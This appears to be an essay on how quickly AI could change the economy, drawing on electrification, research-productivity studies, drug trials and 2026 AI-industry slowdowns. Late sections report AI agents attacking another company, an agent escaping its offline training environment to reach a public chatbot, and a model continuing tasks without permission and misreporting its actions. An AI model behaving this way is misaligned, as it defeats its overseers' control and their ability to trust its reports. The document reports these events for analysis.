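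Many owners therefore bought electric motors and left the rest of the factory unchanged. In an arrangement called group drive, each motor turned a shorter shaft that powered several machines. The large gains came with unit drive, where every machine had its own motor. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings, and stop one section without stopping the others. But architects and engineers had to work out the details for each kind of factory, and few had done it before.

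For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929 this rate was more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

Electricity was not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 real hourly wages were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to use labour well. Ford's assembly line spread in the same years. Power companies also largely escaped regulation by town governments, which made it easier for them to raise money for regional networks, and electricity from these networks became much cheaper.

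### Fast gains near cheap power

If old buildings and inexperience were the main obstacles, the gains should have been slow everywhere. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) tested the simpler explanation that early electricity was too expensive to be worth adopting for most factories. Companies could not yet send power cheaply over long distances, so a factory near a hydroelectric plant had a large advantage.

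The study uses census figures from 1890 to 1940 for 142 industries in 134 urban areas. Some industries, such as flour milling and ice making, used a lot of power before electricity arrived. If electricity raised productivity, these industries' productivity should have grown faster, relative to other industries, in places within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant than elsewhere. This was already happening by 1900. By 1920, nearby hydropower had added about 10% to the productivity growth of a power-hungry industry relative to a less power-hungry one. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the power-hungry industries had also invested more in machinery and changed the kinds of workers they employed.

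When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationwide, ignoring location, they found the familiar long delay. Places with cheap power gained quickly, but most places didn't have it, so the average gain across the country came slowly. This result is part of the evidence behind Noah Smith's point about thresholds of usefulness.

These data describe whole industries within a county, so they cannot show what happened inside individual plants. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) followed individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Those that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Factories near hydropower were more likely to electrify, and the paper links delays in electrification to missing innovations in power transmission and financial markets.

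The new evidence suggests that owners reorganised production within about a decade when the technology was clearly profitable, which weakens the claim that reorganising has to take forty years. AI also lacks the obstacle that held back most of these factories, because a business with an internet connection can buy the same model at the same price anywhere. But a decade is still much longer than the few months between an AI company's models. A business that needs a new building or a licence to use AI properly may take as long to adopt it as a factory owner with a good steam engine took to switch.

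### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can make a business look less productive before making it more productive. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, describes how learning and investment can initially lower measured productivity because they have not yet produced any output. In 2021, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of a line that dips before it rises.

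Suppose a company with 100 employees makes 100 units a year and assigns ten employees to redesign its work around AI. If the other ninety work as before, output falls to 90 units and productivity appears to drop by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but the company's accounts show only the wages spent on it. Once it is finished, all 100 people return to work and make 130 units. Productivity then appears to jump by 44%, although the true gain from start to finish is 30%. The statistics first understate the benefit of the new technology and later overstate how fast that benefit is growing.

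Computers are the usual example of a technology that took years to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A productivity boom followed in the 1990s, after businesses had spent years learning to use computers and the internet had made computers more useful. Paul David had compared computers with electric motors in 1990, before the boom began, and correctly anticipated the delayed gains.

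The J-curve is a dangerous argument to use about AI, however, because disappointing figures fit both a technology that is about to pay off and one that never will. AI has raised programmers' activity far more than their software releases. If this is the bottom of a J-curve, releases should catch up as companies reorganise, even without better models, but they will not if writing code was never what limited them. Tracking releases at the companies that reorganised first would help to show which explanation is right. The electrification data do not settle whether a dip is normal, because the census was taken only every ten years and would have missed a two-year dip.

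### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to use?

Even if businesses adopt inventions quickly, growth could be slow because good inventions are getting scarcer. The eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity that Thorstad cites comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth that research produces divided by the number of researchers. For computer chips, growth is the yearly percentage increase in transistors per chip, which stayed at about 35% from 1971 to 2014. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

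The estimated fall in semiconductor research productivity depends on whose research is counted. In the working-paper version, a narrow definition of semiconductor research gives an eightfold fall, while Intel's research alone gives a fall of nearly 350-fold. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the American economy as a whole, it fell 41-fold from the 1930s. For cotton, however, it rose slightly if research on pests and weeds is included.

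Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They infer ideas from growth rather than counting them, and growth can slow for reasons unrelated to research.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separately examines how many patents a firm gets from its research and how much the firm grows when it gets more patents. The data cover American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, including the many private firms that studies of publicly traded companies leave out.

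| | Bloom and colleagues | Fort and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of ideas | Percentage growth in productivity, chip density or crop yields | Patents, including separate counts of citations and breakthroughs |
| Measure of research | Spending, adjusted for the wages of skilled workers | Each firm's research spending or payroll |
| Finding | The same percentage growth takes far more research | A dollar of research yields at least as many patents as before |
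| Suggested cause of slow growth | Ideas are harder to find | Something outside firms' own research |

In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, this had risen to about 4.6%. If a firm's stock of patents grew ten percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster at the start of the period and 3.7 points faster at the end. But the growth that firms had in common, after allowing for their patents, fell. Between 2007 and 2012, for example, sales at firms with patents fell by 6%, although their new patents alone predicted a 2% rise.

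Patents are an imperfect measure here, because firms may patent smaller ideas than they used to and many important ideas never receive a patent. Fort and colleagues try to address this by counting citations and breakthrough patents, and most of those results agree with their main finding. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, avoid the problem by measuring productivity directly, and find that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. Neither study is an experiment, so the findings may reflect firms spending more on research when they already expected good results.

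Both sides could be partly right. Researchers could each produce ideas at a steady rate while each idea made a smaller percentage difference, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues mean by harder to find. For example, a hundred new patents a year add 10% to a stock of 1,000 but only 1% to a stock of 10,000. Fort and colleagues reply that the total stock of American patents has not been growing more slowly. That is a fair reply for patents as a whole, but it does not explain why chips needed eighteen times the research.

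### What a flood of AI researchers would do

If Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs large numbers of researchers, which AI could supply. Research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 while chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. An AI workforce that quadrupled every year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, would easily make up for that. But making the doublings twice as frequent would take twice the research effort if λ is 1 and four times as much if λ is 0.5, before allowing for the time it takes to build and equip each new factory.

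If Fort and colleagues are right, the extra ideas might raise growth much less than the research equation implies. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws this conclusion and lists possible causes of the drag on firms: the best firms' methods may be spreading more slowly, an ageing population may be starting fewer companies, and market leaders may be using political connections to protect themselves. (Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works for the group.) The evidence does not yet show how much each cause matters. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

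AI could reduce the first of these problems. A small manufacturer that cannot afford consultants can ask a model how the best factories schedule their repairs. But the manufacturer may still lack the money to buy machines, or a manager who wants to make changes.

Scarcer ideas would also slow an AI company's own research, but slow diffusion between firms would hardly affect it. Fort and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with very fast AI research in an otherwise sluggish economy.

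### Medicines and the wait for evidence

In medicine, discovering a drug faster may not make it available much sooner. The figures in the following table are illustrative and assume that discovery takes five years and that trials and approval take another eight.

| | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| AI speeds up discovery tenfold | 6 months | 8 years | 8.5 years |
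| AI also removes two years of delays around the trials | 6 months | 6 years | 6.5 years |

Making discovery ten times as fast shortens the whole process by only about a third. Making it instant would save another six months. In the third row, a modest improvement in the slow stage saves two years, four times as much as that last step to instant discovery.

Clinical trials take years, partly because hospitals have to find suitable patients, companies have to prepare documents, and regulators have to read them. AI could speed up all of this work. It can't shorten the wait to see whether a patient's cancer returns, because results after one year are weak evidence of what will happen by the fifth. The law decides how much of this waiting must happen before a company can sell the drug. Governments can relax the rules in an emergency, but the long-term evidence would still be missing.

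AI could increase the number of new drugs each year even if each drug still took as long to test. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them in parallel, ten times as many medicines would come into use each year after the first 8.5 years. That would require many more patients, doctors and laboratories. AI could also choose better candidates. If one drug in ten currently survived its trials and AI raised this to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines.

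The wait does most harm when one discovery depends on the results of another. In the illustration, a second drug whose design depended on the first drug's trial would arrive after 17 years. This is a problem for the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. Progress that fast is easier to imagine if most of the new treatments can go through trials at the same time. Amodei asks in his essay which other inputs would become scarce once intelligence was plentiful. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, answers in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times, that in cancer research the scarce input is time, because living systems take years to respond.

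A computer model by a researcher at Pfizer gives a rough idea of how the wait interacts with intelligence. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by choosing hypotheses and testing them. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but their tests take just as long as other agents' tests. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time in a digital field and 902 in a physical field, where each test took a hundred times as long.

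In the physical field, a very intelligent agent still finished about nine times as fast as an ordinary one. Mandatory authorisations reduced this kind of advantage, because both agents had to wait for them. In the digital field, adding ten authorisations cut the lead from 8.6 times to 2.8. The simulation shows that an agent can be vastly better at choosing experiments and still progress slowly. It cannot be used to estimate how long real tests must take, because Luuk fixed their length in advance, and its agents do not run thousands of tests at once.

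### What the atomic bomb cost

Medicines take a long time to reach use because gathering evidence is slow, while other technologies are slow because they require building something very large. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, brought some of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos. But Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of nearly $2 billion, according to figures from the historian Alex Wellerstein quoted in The Korea Times. About 80% went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, but that scientists alone could not have built it.

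Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the project's cost, but that share is a poor guide to what intelligence was worth. The plants, which accounted for 80%, used methods that scientists had only just invented, and a better method might have made them much smaller. Gas centrifuges, which later replaced the main wartime process for enriching uranium, need only a small fraction of the electricity that process used. Cleverer physicists could therefore have reduced the cost of the plants as well.

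The project also shows that large construction can be quick. Its plants were producing material for bombs within about three years, because the government paid for several methods at once and started building before the science was finished. A country that wanted an AI-designed technology badly enough could do the same. It would still need steel, electricity and tens of thousands of builders, and it would have to choose which inventions to build this way.

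AI depends on physical production too. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend roughly $760 billion on capital investments in 2026. Algorithms that get more from existing chips can delay the need for some of this investment.

### How AI might get around the slow steps

Simulation is the most obvious way to avoid a slow test. In 1903, Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac because a design that worked as a small model did not work at full size. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, where they could make most of their mistakes cheaply. They still had to fly, but far fewer times than if they had built an aircraft for each shape.

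A wind tunnel works because air behaves in much the same way inside it as outside. Nobody has a comparably reliable model of how a human body will respond to a drug over ten years. AI may help to build one, but researchers will have to check the model's predictions against real patients before regulators have good reason to trust it. The model may therefore save little time on the first drugs it is used for, but it could save years on later ones.

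Robots might speed up construction and laboratory work. Noah Smith thinks physical tasks look conquerable with the kind of AI that already exists, but someone still has to make the robots. A million capable robots would become a billion in ten years if their number doubled every year, or in five years if robots did most of the work in robot factories and the number doubled every six months. These numbers are only illustrative, but with growth like this, physical production could start slowly and still transform the economy within a decade.

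Software avoids much of the delay because its users already own the computers. Anthropic has reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge, a change that took a few years at most. Weather forecasting and some financial markets also give the quick, clear feedback that makes coding and mathematics favourable cases for AI.

Some consequences of AI do not require wide adoption. A trading firm can profit from a better forecast that nobody else has. A government can use a new way of breaking codes without telling its own citizens, and a criminal group needs only one working attack on a bank. Electricity had to reach thousands of factories before it changed the economy, but a single organisation with a decisive lead in software could do great damage before most businesses had begun to reorganise around AI.

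Luuk allows for this in his account of how an AI could become dangerous quickly. Experiments would delay an AI that had to invent a new physical weapon, but not one that gained control of a power grid or an existing weapon, because people would already have done the slow work of building it.

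## Will institutions adapt, resist or deliberately slow AI down?

Many of the slow steps between an invention and its use come from rules and habits. People can change these, and they have more reason to do so when delay does more harm. Delay was extremely harmful in 2020, and British and American regulators authorised a Covid-19 vaccine within eleven months of the virus's genetic sequence being published. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years.

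### How a vaccine took eleven months

A vaccine developer normally finishes each stage before paying for the next. It tests the vaccine on animals, then on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then tens of thousands, before preparing to mass-produce it. In 2020 developers overlapped these stages. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose in March, while animal tests continued. Pfizer and BioNTech combined their small and large trials in one study, so they did not have to stop to set up another. Companies prepared factories before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and British regulators read the results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

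Overlapping the stages saves time but puts more money at risk, because a failure at one stage wastes any money already spent on later ones. Governments carried much of this risk. The United States gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and ordered doses from several companies in advance. It committed up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which American regulators never authorised. Pfizer paid for its own trials, but it had a $1.95 billion American order that depended on the vaccine's success. American law also shielded manufacturers from most injury lawsuits.

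Overlapping the steps of vaccine development could not shorten the wait for trial participants to fall ill. Pfizer's large trial gave about 44,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo, and the result was clear after 170 of them caught Covid-19, 162 of whom had received the placebo. This took less than four months because the virus was spreading quickly. With a disease ten times as rare, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as long or ten times as many volunteers.

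Most drugs lack these advantages, which is the main reason the method has not become normal. Few diseases make it worthwhile for a government to pay for factories that may never produce anything. Regulators moved staff to Covid-19, but they cannot prioritise every drug. Political support also faded, and in August 2025 the American government cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the kind that Moderna and Pfizer had made. If AI produced hundreds of excellent drug candidates, delay would do much more harm in total. But the patients would have many different diseases and no common deadline, so they would find it harder to win the kind of exception governments made in 2020.

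### Cheaper bargains and larger firms

Organisations might also change without an emergency if reorganising became cheap. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying every service in a market has costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing a price and making sure the supplier keeps to the contract. Managing employees is costly too, so a firm tends to grow until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

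AI agents could lower both the cost of running a firm and the cost of using markets, so their effect on firms depends on which falls further. Pathways AI predicts larger firms and more concentrated markets, but also that more people will be able to work for themselves. It argues that information technology has so far done more to make firms easier to run than to make markets easier to use. Future agents may also learn from a firm's private records every day, which would favour large firms because they have more records.

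Anthropic is an early example of a firm doing more in-house. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, for security reasons, and that Claude had sped this up. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading that day.

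Cheap bargaining could also settle disputes that now stop useful projects. Suppose a railway would be worth $10 million to its builder and would cause 2,000 neighbours $2,000 of harm each, a total of $4 million. The builder could compensate everyone and still have $6 million left. But if lawyers charge $5,000 to negotiate with each neighbour, negotiating costs $10 million and the railway is not worth building. If AI agents can do the same work for $50 per neighbour, negotiating costs only $100,000.

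This assumes that the neighbours have a right to compensation and will accept a reasonable amount. If the builder needs everyone's consent, the last neighbour to sign can demand most of the $6 million, and a capable agent might well advise that neighbour to do so. If the builder can persuade the government to override the neighbours, it doesn't have to pay them. Both sides also need a court or someone else to enforce the deal. In Fukuyama's example of city water systems, the state is too weak to do this, and faster negotiation would not make it stronger.

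Cheaper monitoring could help with enforcement. For example, an AI agent could check every invoice a water authority pays, which might give residents more reason to trust the authority. But monitoring also gives power to whoever controls it. Weyl, Evans and White's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* cites a warning by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Sèb Krier that monitoring will push bureaucracies towards central control unless rights of appeal and civil liberties grow along with it. India's digital identity system, which covers more than 1.3 billion people, has done both good and harm. It helped hundreds of millions get financial services, but when it failed to recognise people, some of the poorest lost food rations and pensions.

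Markets of AI agents need enforcement too. Weyl and colleagues consider today's agents dangerously naive because hackers can trick them into revealing their owners' secrets. They suggest that agents start with small exchanges and build a reputation, as people do, under standards shared by all AI companies. Such standards would be a simple form of the agent institutions that Evans and his co-authors want. Without shared standards, agents would trade only within one company's system, and that company would keep most of the gains.

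### Who loses, and what they can block

People who expect to lose from AI can try to stop it instead of bargaining. The guilds Mokyr describes used their influence over city councils, and people today can strike, sue and vote. American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, and the contract that followed limits automation until 2030. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books, and the company agreed in 2025 to pay them $1.5 billion, but the settlement did not limit how fast it could train new models.

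Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If AI can do more of their work, workers lose leverage, so they have a reason to act early, while they can still win restrictions or compensation. Their power as voters lasts longer, because they can vote whether or not anyone needs their labour.

Opponents can affect AI research most directly by blocking data centres, and they have already stopped some American projects. Scripps News reports that voters have elected governors to curb data centre construction. Opposition led to a milder result in Canada, where Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the government announced a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies. The companies promised to limit noise and pollution from new data centres and to work with local people on water and electricity. Neither response would stop a company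 from finding better algorithms for the chips it already has.

### Vinge's argument about rivals

If one country slows AI down, another may overtake it. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, argued in 1993 that this makes restraint futile. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he claimed that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning such advances only ensures that "someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

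The history of biological weapons partly supports him. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections. Yet the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, did not suffer a military defeat or lose its position because of it.

Other cases are evidence against Vinge's view. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections, alliances and controls on nuclear material made the weapons harder to build or less worth having. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The next year, researchers agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, and then resumed the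 work. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 for editing the genes of human embryos that became babies, although it could have tried to lead the world in this technology.

These examples suggest that restraint lasts longer when countries lose little by it or can easily see whether others are cheating. Governments now think they would lose a lot by slowing AI. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a Cold War playbook.

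Governments would find it much harder to enforce a limit on a software intelligence explosion than a limit on new chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide, but a better training algorithm may leave no trace outside the company that found it.

Vinge's argument also concerns whether a technology will arrive more than when. A country that is a year ahead can wait six months and still be first. Amodei thinks the American lead over China leaves room for reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and believes the lead is larger than Amodei thinks.

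### Companies that slowed themselves

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown but did not ask companies to stop training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during the July cybersecurity test. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian states.

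The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support for Dario Amodei's call to slow AI down, but companies cannot easily slow down together. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) explains that competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so Amodei asked the American government for possible exemptions. It also quotes Joe Benton, a former Anthropic employee, who writes that safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race, and that others will replace careful people if they stop.

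OpenAI had already slowed down for its own reasons. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new safeguards, including monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A constant overhead like this delays an intelligence explosion but doesn't prevent one.

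On 20 September an OpenAI agent that should have been offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause a run after a likely serious breach if they could not identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. After the September incident, the company stopped training its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that training resumed in October with internet access cut off.

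OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and did not always describe its actions accurately. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's December comparison, so waiting may have helped. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its safety requirements are slowing releases.

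Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the delay to move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original or the new date, and that the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn. Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, so it is unlikely to have invented the delay.

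### A speed limit between generations

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes "speed limits" as part of a law for all leading companies, and Mynavi News reports that he has a length of 60 to 90 days in mind.

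The mathematician Olle Häggström finds a 14-day waiting period absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would be enough to reach dangerous capabilities once full recursive self-improvement begins. The table applies each waiting period to that assumption.

| Wait after each model | Most generations possible in a year | Total wait over six generations |
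|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | About 1 year |
| 90 days | 4 | About 1.5 years |

Only the longer periods come close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Even these figures are upper limits on the delay, because the company can continue its research with the previous model during the wait and could put more improvements into each generation. But a fixed wait, like a fixed safety test, slows fast research the most. A 90-day wait adds a quarter to a one-year cycle but quadruples a one-month cycle.

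The company decides which research counts as improving capabilities and which as safety work, and it can end the experiment at any time. David Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), asks why a company that is winning the race should be trusted to set the pace. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough and wants the authorities to be able to stop unsafe training. Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that its audits and tests would have much force, because an uncooperative company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little.

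### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Governments have so far preferred voluntary promises. Trump had called fears that AI could endanger humanity a hoax, but on 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

On 9 November, France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to let qualified outside experts evaluate their models, disclose known risks and create ways of shutting the models down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale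 harm.

The American treasury secretary attended the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign either. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Even if every signatory kept its promises, the reported commitments would not limit how fast anyone develops AI. They could still make a later limit easier to enforce, because a government needs independent tests and incident reports to know when to apply one.

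### What a few extra years are worth

Smith objects that slowing down would achieve little even if it worked. He calculates that if governments and companies halved the pace of progress, an intelligence explosion due in 2028 would begin in 2030, and one due in 2032 would begin in about 2037. He thinks that only a complete halt could prevent the explosion and that a halt is impossible, although a sufficiently frightened world could manage a slowdown. He also expects AI safety research to fall behind as soon as the explosion starts. Häggström also doubts that slowing down is enough, but concludes that companies must stop.

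The value of a few years' delay depends on what people could finish in that time. Suppose AI will be able to start an intelligence explosion in two years, and researchers need three years to learn how to make such AI safe. A two-year delay would give them time to finish, but it would hardly matter if the research needed twenty years. Amodei thinks the extra time would be well spent now because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to show the faults that researchers need to study, such as deception and cheating.

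Smith's calculation also covers only the time before an explosion begins. A waiting period between generations would still apply afterwards, so it could spread the explosion over years and give people several chances to intervene. This works only if governments can enforce the rule on a company that is close to a decisive lead, which is when the company has the most reason to break it.

Extra time is especially useful to institutions that act slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. A legislature might take about two years to pass one complicated law, and two years may be a long time in AI research.

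### Limits that depend on decisions

Very few institutional limits are fixed. Regulators could not make participants in Covid-19 vaccine trials catch the disease sooner, but they could decide how many cases were enough and which other steps could happen at the same time. Outside AI companies, institutions therefore seem mostly to cause delay, which governments can shorten if they are willing to pay for failures and compensate those who lose out. Where the losers are powerful or the state cannot keep its promises, the delay may last for decades.

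AI companies can choose to slow down, and they decided when to end the pauses of 2026, which lasted weeks. A government could also force them to slow down. That year the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its two most capable models, and within hours the company switched them off for every customer.
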